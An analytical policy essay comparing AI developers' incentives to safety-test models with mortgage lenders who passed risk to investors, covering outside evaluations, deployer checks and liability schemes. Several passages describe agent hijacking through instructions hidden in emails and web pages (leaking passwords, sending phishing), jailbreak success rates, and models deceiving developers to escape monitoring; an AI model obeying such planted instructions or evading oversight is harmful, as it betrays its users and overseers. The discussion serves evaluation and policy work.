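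| Outsiders | SecureBio helped run tests; METR and others reviewed the methods | Five organisations and individual security testers |
| Time | 14 business days to carry out any recommendation | Longest outside access was two to three weeks |
| Published | Model card, research paper, METR's approved review | Model card with extracts from outside reports; some findings stayed private |

GPT-5.5 had more outside testers than gpt-oss, and they examined a wider range of dangers, but OpenAI assumed a more determined attacker when it tested gpt-oss. The time limits for the two models measure different things, but neither gave outside testers more than about three weeks. Many OpenAI employees began using GPT-5.5 before its outside tests finished, so those tests could not protect the company from faults that appeared in the meantime.

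This comparison doesn't support the idea that OpenAI took less care because others would carry the risk. It suggests that publishing weights has opposite effects on a developer's incentive to test. The developer may bear a smaller share of any loss, but it can't fix mistakes later.

The second effect can outweigh the first, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose a hidden fault causes $100,000 of harm a month. The developer of a hosted model finds and fixes it after one month, but in downloaded copies of an open-weight model it lasts two years and causes $2.4 million of harm. If the developer bears 50% of the loss from the hosted model and 5% of the loss from the open-weight model, finding the fault before release saves it $50,000 on the hosted model and $120,000 on the open-weight one. The open-weight developer has more reason to test unless its share of the loss is below about 2%.

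OpenAI also judged the results differently because it could not recall the model after release. Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much danger gpt-oss would add to what was already available. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Comparing a model with those already available is sensible for a single release, but if every developer does it, each new model raises the level of danger that the next developer treats as normal. One developer's careless release can then make it easier for more cautious developers to justify their own.

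### Google's Gemma and Gemini

Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, its hosted model, for all five dangers in the table of nine companies. Outside testers had access for at most two to three weeks, with the filters relevant to their work switched off. Google wrote the summary of their findings and had the final say over what it included. Google also changed the model after the last round of safety tests, but it described the changes.

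The record for Gemma is less clear. Wallace and colleagues cite 2024 papers on Gemma and on Meta's Llama as examples of open-weight releases whose developers estimated harm from how often a model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a weak guide to harm when anyone can train the refusals away. But this criticism comes from a competitor and leaves out part of the testing. Google's 2024 report on Gemma 2 gave results for hacking, persuasion and the model's ability to copy itself to other computers, based partly on tests Google had developed for Gemini. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 described trials in which volunteers planned attacks with and without the model's help.

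In 2024, Google used some of the same dangerous-capability tests on models it hosted (Gemini) and models it gave away (Gemma). Meta ran trials with people on an open-weight model, and none of the nine companies reported such trials for their main models in 2026. Neither Google's tests nor Meta's trials fit a simple rule that developers neglect whatever they give away. But these examples are older, and they don't establish that Google put as much effort into testing Gemma as Gemini.

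### Meta's change from open to hosted models

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Meta, which released Llama 4 with public weights in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that Meta disclosed enough to answer 20% of their questions about risks and none of their questions about mitigations. Meta did not name any outside company that had evaluated Llama 4's risks, and it was not among the four developers that tested for risks before release and published the results.

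A year later, Meta reported much more about Muse Spark, which it kept on its own servers. The safety report covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. According to the Future of Life Institute, eight outside organisations took part, though some advised on threats and test design rather than running tests. At the highest level of access, they could use a version without refusals or filters. The work finished before the model was widely used inside Meta, but the company did not say how long the testers had. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the index.

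This is consistent with developers testing more when they keep more of the risk, since Meta runs Muse Spark in its own products and has no separate deployer to blame. But Muse Spark was also newer and more capable, and California's law on publishing risk assessments took effect between the two releases. Comparing models from the same company controls for differences between companies, but not for changes over time.

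The test results may also have influenced how Meta could release the model. Without safeguards, Muse Spark met Meta's threshold for high chemical and biological risk. With them, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower and went ahead. Those safeguards offer much less protection once a user can remove them, so a developer that gets such a result has good reason not to publish the weights. This can make hosted models look more carefully tested than open ones. If a company tests ten models with equal care, finds serious dangers in three, then studies those three further and keeps them on its servers, its hosted models will have longer safety reports than its open ones.

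### Other reasons for differences in testing

More capable models need more tests, whoever runs them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, places the hosted model Astra at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, one step above High. With suitable tools and access, Astra can discover new security holes in many well-defended systems and plan attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI had never rated a model so highly, and it required stronger safeguards. Attributing the whole difference between Astra's tests and those of gpt-oss to the form of release would therefore be misleading.

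Governments also examine the strongest models more closely. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a programme in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Neither the government's scrutiny nor this programme depends on how much of the loss OpenAI expects to pass to deployers.

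A developer's budget also matters. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total to develop. If imitating a well-funded attacker cost $1 million in computing, the minimum OpenAI's study assumed, repeating that study would add a tenth to the model's cost. A small developer might skip the study even if it expected to pay for any harm its model caused. For a company that spends billions, the study would be a minor expense.

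Governments require different kinds of evidence. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and to say how much outsiders were involved. China requires security assessments before some AI services launch, but according to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule there explicitly addresses the extreme dangers covered by the institute's index. A Chinese developer may therefore have done substantial testing for its government without that testing appearing in a public report about bioweapons or misalignment.

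Europe has a similar gap between testing and publication. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which calls for tests of models that pose systemic risk. But Wan and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose little to the public. The lack of public test results for Mistral Large 3 could mean that Mistral tested the model poorly, that it reported the results privately, or that the model falls outside the strictest duties.

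Wan and colleagues point out that reporting a model's risks could make lawsuits against its developer more likely. A developer that bears more liability might therefore test more but publish less. In that case, researchers who judged the developer's care by the length of its safety reports would wrongly conclude that liability had made it less careful.

Release records also omit models that a developer decides not to release. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports one such decision. Similarly, a sample of completed mortgages omits the applications that a careful lender rejects. A study of only released models would miss the cases where testing had its largest effect.

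### Why AI has no equivalent of the mortgage studies

The best mortgage studies used hundreds of thousands of loans, or compared many banks when selling loans became difficult. They could also measure defaults, and sometimes the time a lender spent on each application. Major AI developers release far fewer models, don't publish comparable records of their testing hours, and decide for themselves which models to open. No sudden event has forced a large group of developers to keep risks they had planned to pass on.

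Comparing the testing of models just above and just below 10²⁵ computing operations, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, would not show whether bearing losses affects how much developers test. The law itself requires more testing above the threshold, which could explain any jump. Comparisons of mortgages around the credit-score cutoff of 620 had the same flaw, because lenders' own rules called for different screening on each side of it. Developers can also avoid the EU threshold by training a model slightly less.

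A useful study needs a change that shifts who pays for harm without altering testing duties, and a comparison group that the change does not affect. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes close, because it lets injured people claim compensation from a developer but doesn't cover a business's own losses.

Researchers could compare how a developer tests the same model for two kinds of faults: those that could injure someone, such as dangerous advice about electrical wiring, and those that cost only businesses money, such as errors in invoices. The developer, its country, the model's capability and the form of release would then be the same for both. Comparing European with American releases would not work well, because a developer usually tests a model once for the whole world.

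Suppose developers spent an average of 400 hours testing for injuries and 400 testing for business losses before the directive, and 520 and 440 hours afterwards. Testing for injuries rose by 120 hours and testing for business losses by 40, so the estimated effect of the new liability is the difference of 80 hours. Developers whose models clearly fall under the directive's exemption for non-commercial free software would provide a further check. If liability caused the change, they should not shift towards testing for injuries in the same way.

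This design would test the central claim in the comparison with mortgages, that bearing losses affects testing, but it would not measure the effect of publishing weights. However, lawsuits over chatbots and children could increase testing for injuries at the same time, and some tests cover both kinds of fault. Developers have known about the directive since 2024, so the records would have to start before then. The researchers would also need access to internal logs. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028, and the auditors will see unredacted safety material, but the public will get only a redacted report.

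A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. A government agency that buys many specialised models from smaller developers could randomly choose half the contracts before testing begins and require those developers to pay 20% of any verified losses from faults in their models. The agency would bear all such losses under the remaining contracts. Every developer would log its testing hours. Because a developer could spend many hours on useless checks, an independent laboratory would also run the same hidden tests on each finished model.

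Such a trial needs many models. If a model's testing time typically differs from the average by about 40 hours (the standard deviation), a trial with 100 models in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 16 hours between the groups. With ten models in each group, the difference would have to be about 50 hours for the same chance of detection. There are too few leading models for the larger trial, and small contractors may respond differently from a company like OpenAI, whose reputation is worth far more than any single contract.

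## What deployers can find out about a model's safety

A developer that cuts its tests short saves money, but it keeps the whole saving only if deployers can't tell. Deployers may not need to see the tests to tell, because they can question a model themselves before building on it. Investors in mortgage pools had no such way to judge quality, since they couldn't interview the borrowers again. But questioning a model works much better for finding common faults than rare ones.

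### Visible and hidden evidence

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. The table compares what deployers can learn about a model from benchmark scores and other evidence with what loan buyers could learn about loans.

| Evidence about a model | Can a deployer get it before launch? | Closest counterpart in mortgage lending |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on public benchmarks | Yes | The borrower's credit score |
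| The developer's documentation | Yes, but the developer chooses much of the content | The loan file |
| Answers to the deployer's own questions | Yes | Files on a random sample of loans |
| Training data | Usually a summary at most | No close counterpart |
| Tests the developer skipped or didn't report | No | A loan officer's unrecorded doubts |
| Failures that occur once in many thousands of uses | Rarely | Losses that appear only when house prices fall |

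Skipped and unreported tests are the clearest case of soft information. A long safety report doesn't show that a developer was careful, because a careless developer can publish one too. Rare failures differ because the developer may not know about them either.

Benchmark questions can leak into a model's training data, and the model may then score well without being good at the task. Deployers can't inspect the data to rule this out, so they learn more from tests whose questions are secret.

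Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that developers publish ability results more often than safety results, and that companies choosing a model may have to rely on partial documentation or outside analysis. A good score on one property can't replace a missing score on another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites studies in which training that improved one property, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse.

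Even a deployer that discovers a fault may not be able to do much about it. Hopkins and colleagues point out that software built around one model's quirks can be expensive to move to another. Large business customers can put pressure on a developer, but a small toymaker probably can't. Safety information is therefore most useful before a deployer has committed to a model.

### Outside tests that found differences

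The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests some models after release. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

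One group of CAISI's tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI agent will read. An email might contain an order to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Agents built on the most secure of the three DeepSeek models were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

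In other tests, which used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's refusals), the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Public weights alone probably don't explain the gap. One of the four American models, gpt-oss, also has public weights, and it answered at most 32% of the requests if the 8% is a simple average of all four.

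The results for a later Chinese open-weight model were more mixed. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported no results on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran its own tests:

- **Hijacking:** CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation and hid them in emails, calendar events and documents. None of them worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks, the model held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.
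- **Hacking:** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws without an openly malicious purpose.
- **Biology:** It answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than American ones.

A single safety score would not have shown this pattern. A deployer building an email assistant might reasonably choose GLM-5.2 over another open-weight model because it resists hijacking. A deployer offering a public coding tool would have more reason to worry that the model helps users with attacks.

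An article in Just Security argues that models' vulnerability to jailbreaks and hijacking is measurable, so the US government and developers could write standards for it. NIST could publish these standards but couldn't make them binding. If outsiders can easily measure a vulnerability, information about it is no longer soft, and a developer that neglects it risks losing customers. The article also claims that no Chinese model would come close to meeting such standards, but GLM-5.2's results on hijacking cast doubt on this.

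Outside test results can also come quickly. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint project of Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, appeared on 23 July. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the tests. It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the assessment used only a few benchmarks.

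### Selective scores and the limits of outside tests

A developer can give a misleading impression without publishing a false number. By DeepSeek's own results, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months. When CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's science tests, it got the same result, so the disagreement seems to come mainly from the choice of benchmarks. On a public software test, V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

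These scores measure ability, not safety, but a developer could select its safety results in the same way. Deployers would then need an outsider to run the tests that the developer left out, which outsiders don't always do. When CAISI evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, it reported on ability, censorship and popularity but not on safeguards.

CAISI isn't a neutral party. In NIST's news release about DeepSeek, the US Commerce Secretary used CAISI's findings to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Tests from other countries would therefore be useful too. But a body that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would be unlikely to report that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack.

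Test results also depend on how a deployer runs the model. CAISI warns that GLM-5.2 might perform differently through Z.ai's API, especially in tests of security and safeguards. Anyone who hosts the model can remove its refusals, so the tests measure only how easily someone could misuse it through prompts.

A deployer may hear that a model has gone through government testing but be unable to find out what the tests involved. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

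### Inconsistent and rare failures

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. For one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96–98% correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they scored between about 81% and 92%, with an average of 86%.

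Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly will get all four of four independent questions right only 89% of the time. A customer who uses a chatbot for four related steps cares whether all four are right, but a deployer that sees only the 97% may not consider how often that will happen.

The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results matter less for a text-only product. The exam measures accuracy on simple tasks, not safety. But a safeguard can be inconsistent in the same way, so a user who gets a refusal may get an answer by asking again.

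A test designed to trigger failures, such as dangerous behaviour, doesn't show how often they will occur in normal use, as Zhao (2026) explains in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. DeepSeek's 94%, for example, is not a forecast of how many of a deployer's customers will receive harmful answers. Zhao defines reliability as the chance that a service will work without failure for particular users under particular conditions, so the same model can be much more reliable for one deployer than for another.

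A deployer can estimate this chance by testing the model on questions like those its customers ask, but rare faults require a lot of questions. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, it needs about three times as many independent trials as the average number of uses between failures:

| How often the model fails | Trials needed | Failures per day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 uses | About 300 | 10,000 |
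| Once in 1,000 uses | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Once in 100,000 uses | About 300,000 | 10 |

Loan buyers had an easier task than deployers do. If 5% of the files in a pool overstate the borrower's income, a buyer who properly checks 200 files should find about ten. A deployer that asks a model 200 questions has only an 18% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses. The trial numbers in the table may also be too low, because trials aren't always independent. Zhao notes that earlier turns in a conversation can affect later failures.

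Deployers' tests therefore give developers a stronger incentive to fix common faults than rare ones. Suppose both kinds cause the same total loss and cost the same to prevent, and deployers see and pay for 60% of the work on common faults but none of the work on rare ones. Under the effort formula, a developer that bears 5% of the loss puts about twelve times as much effort into the common faults as into the rare ones.

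Models are becoming more predictable in some respects. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) repeatedly offered OpenAI models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and a 50% chance of winning 20. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, the models' choices generally depended less and less on details such as the order of the options. A deployer can learn more from a small test when a model is consistent, because a slight change of wording is less likely to change the result. But Mikaelson and colleagues caution that choices between simple bets may not predict how an agent will behave when doing real work.

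### How companies check the models they buy

There is little good survey evidence on what deployers check. RiskTemplate's *72% of Banks Don't Know Which Vendors Use AI* (2026) reports that, in a survey that year by the risk-management company Ncontracts, 72% of financial institutions were only "partially aware" of which suppliers used AI, and none felt extremely confident about managing the risks. Most of the teams responsible had one or two people for more than 300 suppliers. Two people working 250 days a year could spend at most about 1.7 working days on each supplier, which leaves no time for thousands of trials.

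This evidence is weak because the survey measured awareness and confidence, not testing, and RiskTemplate offers advice on solving the problem it describes. But regulators expect banks to supervise their suppliers, so companies in less regulated industries may well do less.

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb observes in *Managing AI Risk* that many organisations vet AI suppliers under their ordinary supplier policies. A deployer might learn from a typical questionnaire that a supplier encrypts its data and has insurance, but wouldn't learn that the supplier's chatbot sometimes tells customers a live wire is safe to touch.

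Such deployers are more like the mortgage investors who relied on credit ratings than like the banks that bought loans in Gorton and Pennacchi's study. They differ from the deployers in Tsoy's model, who know how safe an AI model is and make up any shortfall in safety themselves. A company that doesn't know which of its suppliers use AI can't make up for tests that a developer skipped.

### Whether developers and deployers rely on each other

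Firms that build AI agents should be better at checking models than most deployers, since AI is their product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents. The researchers collected public information up to the end of 2025 and asked the companies for corrections. They looked for 45 facts about each agent, eight of them about safety, and found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and only three had documented tests by outsiders.

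Just four agents in the index had a safety report on the agent itself, rather than only on the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. No agent built on another company's model had one, even though most agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer, who led the study, says that many companies "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning, and the model's developer may never have tested that combination. For example, Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Perplexity's Comet, an agent that browses the web with little supervision. In 2025, security researchers showed that an attacker could take control of Comet by hiding instructions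 in a web page.

Developers rely on deployers too, as their standard terms leave each deployer to decide whether a model's output suits its product. Some deployers pass part of that job on to their own customers. HubSpot, a business software company, lets customers assemble agents from templates that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot reported that a security firm had tested the system for weaknesses, but it didn't publish the method or the results. It also left customers responsible for many of the safeguards on their own agents. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't foresee every use and that its customers can't inspect the underlying model.

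Williams and colleagues describe the same gap between developers and firms that modify their models. The firms may lack the access or information to find the risks they create, and the developer can't predict every change. Modifications can also undo the developer's safeguards, so the final product may be unsafe even if the original model was screened well.

None of this proves that either side tests less because it expects the other to test. Companies may run tests they don't publish, and only four of the companies in the index gave substantive comments. Some division of labour also makes sense. A developer can test once for faults that affect every product, and a toymaker can more easily find out what its bear tells children. FoloToy didn't need secret information from OpenAI to do this, since PIRG found the bear's faults in the finished toy.

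The two sets of checks may overlap or shrink, which would let more faults reach the public. Suppose a developer catches 90% of faults and a deployer running different tests catches 90% of the rest, so that 1% reach the public. If the deployer repeats the developer's tests instead, 10% get through. If they run different tests but each catches only 70% of the faults present, because it trusts the other to find what it misses, 9% get through. The deployer could correct for this if it knew the developer had cut back, but it can't see that tests were skipped.

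## Ways to make AI developers keep part of the risk

Deployers can't reward a developer for testing if they can't tell which tests it skipped. Another way to encourage testing is to make the developer bear more of the loss when a model causes harm. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several ways to do this, but none has evidence comparable to that for the 5% rule, after which lenders made safer commercial property loans.

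### A $100 million harm

Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of causing a $100 million harm for which its developer would be fully liable. Better testing would halve that chance, saving society an expected $1 million a year. The table shows who would pay for the harm and how much the developer would save each year through better testing. A deductible is the part of a loss that the insured company pays instead of its insurer. The savings exclude any change in insurance premiums.

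| Arrangement | Developer pays | Others pay | Unpaid harm | Developer's yearly saving from testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps a 5% share | $5m | $95m | $0 | $50,000 |
| Insurance with a $20m deductible | $20m | $80m | $0 | $200,000 |
| Developer has $2m in assets and no insurance | $2m | $0 | $98m | $20,000 |
| Developer has $2m in assets and a $20m deductible, and the insurer pays victims in full | $2m | $98m | $0 | $20,000 |

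If the testing costs $150,000 a year, only the developer in the second row will do it. In the last row, the developer owes its insurer $18 million that it doesn't have, so the insurer would probably ask for a deposit or refuse to sell the policy.

A deductible works like a first-loss slice. It gives the developer a strong reason to prevent accidents but little reason to limit a large one. If quick action could reduce the harm from $100 million to $60 million, a developer with a $20 million deductible would pay $20 million either way, while one with a 5% share would save $2 million by acting. A policy could combine the two, so that the developer pays the first $20 million and 5% of the rest. The developer would then pay $24 million if the harm reached $100 million and $22 million if it was kept to $60 million.

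### Liability that contracts cannot remove

A developer can't use contracts to limit what it owes to third parties, but it can have a deployer agree to reimburse it for what it pays them. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, would let companies in the AI supply chain divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who had no say in the contract.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that American states could adopt. It imposes strict liability, so a developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The bill covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. It applies when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims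 could sue regardless of any terms they had accepted, and a deployer's promise to reimburse the developer would be void.

Tsoy's argument about fees suggests that such a ban might change only the price of access, provided deployers know how safe the model is. Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, and a fix would halve that chance. If the deployer has promised to cover the loss, the developer gains nothing from a fix that the deployer can't see. If the law voids that promise, the developer may raise its fee by $200,000 a year to cover the expected loss. But once it has set the fee, the fix reduces its expected losses by $100,000 a year. The ban matters most when a deployer could afford to keep its promise but can't judge the model.

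Liability to third parties also suits open-weight models because it doesn't depend on fees. Under the model bill, a developer that publishes weights is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those caused by altered versions. Someone who removes a model's refusals but isn't a large developer would owe nothing under the bill, though other laws might still apply. The original developer could therefore have to pay for harm caused by another person's recklessness.

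The thresholds also leave a gap. A $100 million harm to property wouldn't count unless it also disrupted critical infrastructure or the year's total passed $1 billion. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) covers product liability more generally and treats the developer as the AI model's manufacturer unless someone else has altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Courts deciding whether a model was defective would consider how rigorously the developer had tested it before release, which would give developers a direct reason to test and keep records.

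### Warranties about testing

New Century had to buy back a loan if it had broken a promise about that loan. A deployer can't return a year's use of a model, but a developer could promise to refund fees, repair the model or pay for damage if a statement about its testing proved false. It could guarantee, for example, that it had run certain tests on the final version and disclosed every result. Such a warranty would address soft information, because the developer knows whether the statement is true and its records can later show whether it is.

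A refund can be a strong deterrent if one broken promise entitles every deployer to it. Suppose a developer saves $1 million by skipping a promised test, and there is a 5% chance that someone finds out. It has 1,000 deployers that each pay $200,000 a year. If all of them then get a year's fees back, the expected cost of skipping the test is $10 million. If each must prove its own case in private arbitration and only ten do so, the expected cost is $100,000, which is less than the developer saves.

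A developer could get around the warranty by promising only easy tests, or by changing the model afterwards. If it promises only that it knows of no serious fault, it has a reason not to look for one. Deployers could also abuse a warranty by demanding a full refund over a trivial error in the records, so the payment should depend on how serious the breach was.

Warranties work best for API access, since the developer collects fees and can repair the model on its own servers. But a bankrupt developer can't refund anyone, so a warranty is worth more if money is set aside to pay refunds.

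### Deposits and capital reserves

A developer could put that money in escrow, meaning that a neutral party holds it until the conditions for payment are met. Hua and colleagues built a system that does this for AI agents. It works in four steps:

1. The agent's provider makes a promise that software can check, such as never emailing anyone outside an approved list, and deposits money to back it.
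2. The system records the agent's actions and gives the user a signed digital fingerprint of the record, which would reveal later changes.
3. A user who suspects a breach files a claim and puts down a small bond, which discourages baseless claims.
4. An independent verifier checks the record against the promise. If the provider doesn't supply a matching record within three days, the user wins.

In tests on existing agent benchmarks, the system caught at least one breach in 63.6% of the runs that contained a breach. This rose to 79.8% when agents recorded permissions and other security details in a structured form. Both versions raised false alarms in about 7% of cases. If false alarms occurred at random, a user who filed baseless claims could profit unless the bond was at least about 7–8% of the payout.

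Users could also trick an agent into breaking a promise and then claim the payout. Hua and colleagues accept this risk because they think an agent should keep its promises even when a user tries to manipulate it. A harder problem is that one fault can affect every user at once. If a deposit covers ten payouts and 1,000 users have valid claims, most of them must wait for the provider to add money. The system also pays only registered users, and the amount is fixed regardless of the actual loss.

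For larger harms, a regulator could require developers to hold capital in reserve, as banks do. Purnanandam found that the link between resale and defaults was strongest at thinly capitalised banks, which supports this idea. If setting aside $20 million costs a developer 8% a year more than the money earns, the reserve costs $1.6 million a year. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 26 minutes, on average, in the first half of 2026, but a developer with $2 million couldn't create the reserve.

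A large company could try to avoid the rule by releasing its model through a subsidiary with few assets. To prevent this, the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill also covers any parent company that manages the subsidiary's AI work day to day.

Regulators would also need to define when a developer loses its deposit. The July 2026 version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) has a list of "critical safety incidents" they could use, which includes theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But a developer that would lose $20 million by reporting such an incident has a strong reason to hide it, so the penalty for hiding an incident would have to be larger than the deposit.

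### Insurers and developer-paid auditors

Compulsory insurance can protect victims when a developer can't afford to compensate them. But Weil and Arnold point out that insurance alone won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause, because it covers only harm for which they are liable.

The main alternative is to have licensed private organisations audit developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that, under most of these proposals, developers would choose and pay their auditors. It argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money.

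Suppose an extra test costs $300,000 and leads to a fix that lowers the chance of a $100 million harm by one percentage point. An insurer that would pay $80 million of the damages saves $800,000 on average, so it has reason to demand the test. An auditor that charges a flat fee loses $300,000 by running the test and might also lose its client.

Insurers may also have too little incentive to require testing. If an insurer passes 90% of its losses to reinsurers, which are companies that insure other insurers, the test saves it only $80,000, and it won't demand the test unless the reinsurers do. The originate-to-distribute problem then recurs between the insurer and its reinsurers. An insurer also has no financial reason to care about harm above the maximum it has agreed to pay, and it may offer cheap cover to win customers.

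*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a research memo, considers how insurance might change the behaviour of developers, claimants, courts and legislatures. For example, victims may sue more readily when they know an insurer can pay. According to the memo, deductibles, premiums based on risk and direct oversight by insurers can control most of the bad effects, but they don't solve the problem of companies that can't pay, or of accidents that produce many claims at once.

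Policymakers have so far moved faster on auditing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five approved auditing organisations. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

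Anthropic has proposed to Congress that developers be allowed to pay their evaluators if the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would rule out a bonus for a good result, but it might not stop a developer from choosing a more lenient evaluator the following year. A regulator could prevent that by assigning the evaluators itself.

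Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, told Fortune (2026) that large companies buying AI models, insurers or investors might demand audits. An insurer that relies on an audit has good reason to reject a lenient one if the insurer keeps enough of the risk itself.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers may be unable to cover the largest AI disasters because they have no long record of losses to base prices on and because one accident could cost more than an insurer owns. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers use catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes.

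A separate legal entity sells the bonds and keeps investors' money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon. If an AI disaster defined in the contract occurs, investors lose some or all of their money, which pays for the damage. Otherwise they get it back at the end of the term. Because the money is set aside from the start, victims don't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

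Investors will buy the bonds only if the coupon is much larger than their expected loss. AI Frontiers assumes that they would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want that 2% plus four to six times as much again, which makes the coupon 10–14% of the amount covered. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could cover roughly $350–500 million. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, partly because regulators might require developers to buy cover.

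The bond's structure is similar to the one that passed New Century's loans to investors. A developer that buys $100 million of cover pays nothing more if a $100 million disaster happens, so its only financial reason to prevent one is the coupon, the interest it pays investors. AI Frontiers therefore proposes tying the coupon to an independent index of each developer's safety practices, which would work much like a credit rating.

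Tying the coupon to a safety index could give developers a very strong incentive to test. If the coupon is five times the expected loss, $100 million of cover might cost $12 million a year. Testing that halves the chance of a disaster would then save the developer $6 million a year if the index fully reflects the improvement, although it reduces expected harm by only about $1 million. If the index doesn't reflect the improvement, the developer saves nothing. A cosmetic change that produces the same movement in the index is also worth $6 million. Because the high price of cover makes appearing safe so profitable, the bonds need a better index than the credit ratings that mortgage investors relied on.

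Keeping the first loss gives the developer some incentive to test that doesn't depend on the index. If it bears the first $20 million and the bond covers the next $80 million, testing saves it $200,000 a year even if investors don't notice the testing. That is a fifth of what the testing is worth to society. If the developer kept the first $50 million, the saving would rise to $500,000. The rule would also have to stop the developer from buying separate insurance for its first loss, just as the 5% rule bans hedging.

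AI Frontiers describes three kinds of event that could trigger a payout:

- **A court award** matches the payment to proven damages but may take years.
- **A measurable event**, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, allows a quick payment but may not correspond to real harm.
- **Total losses across the industry** avoid disputes about which developer was responsible, but they weaken each developer's incentive because all of them share the cost.

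A contract could combine the first two by moving the money into escrow after a measurable event and paying it out once a court confirms liability. A developer that controls the records showing whether the event occurred could delay or avoid a payout, much as sponsors of commercial property deals could delay appraisals.

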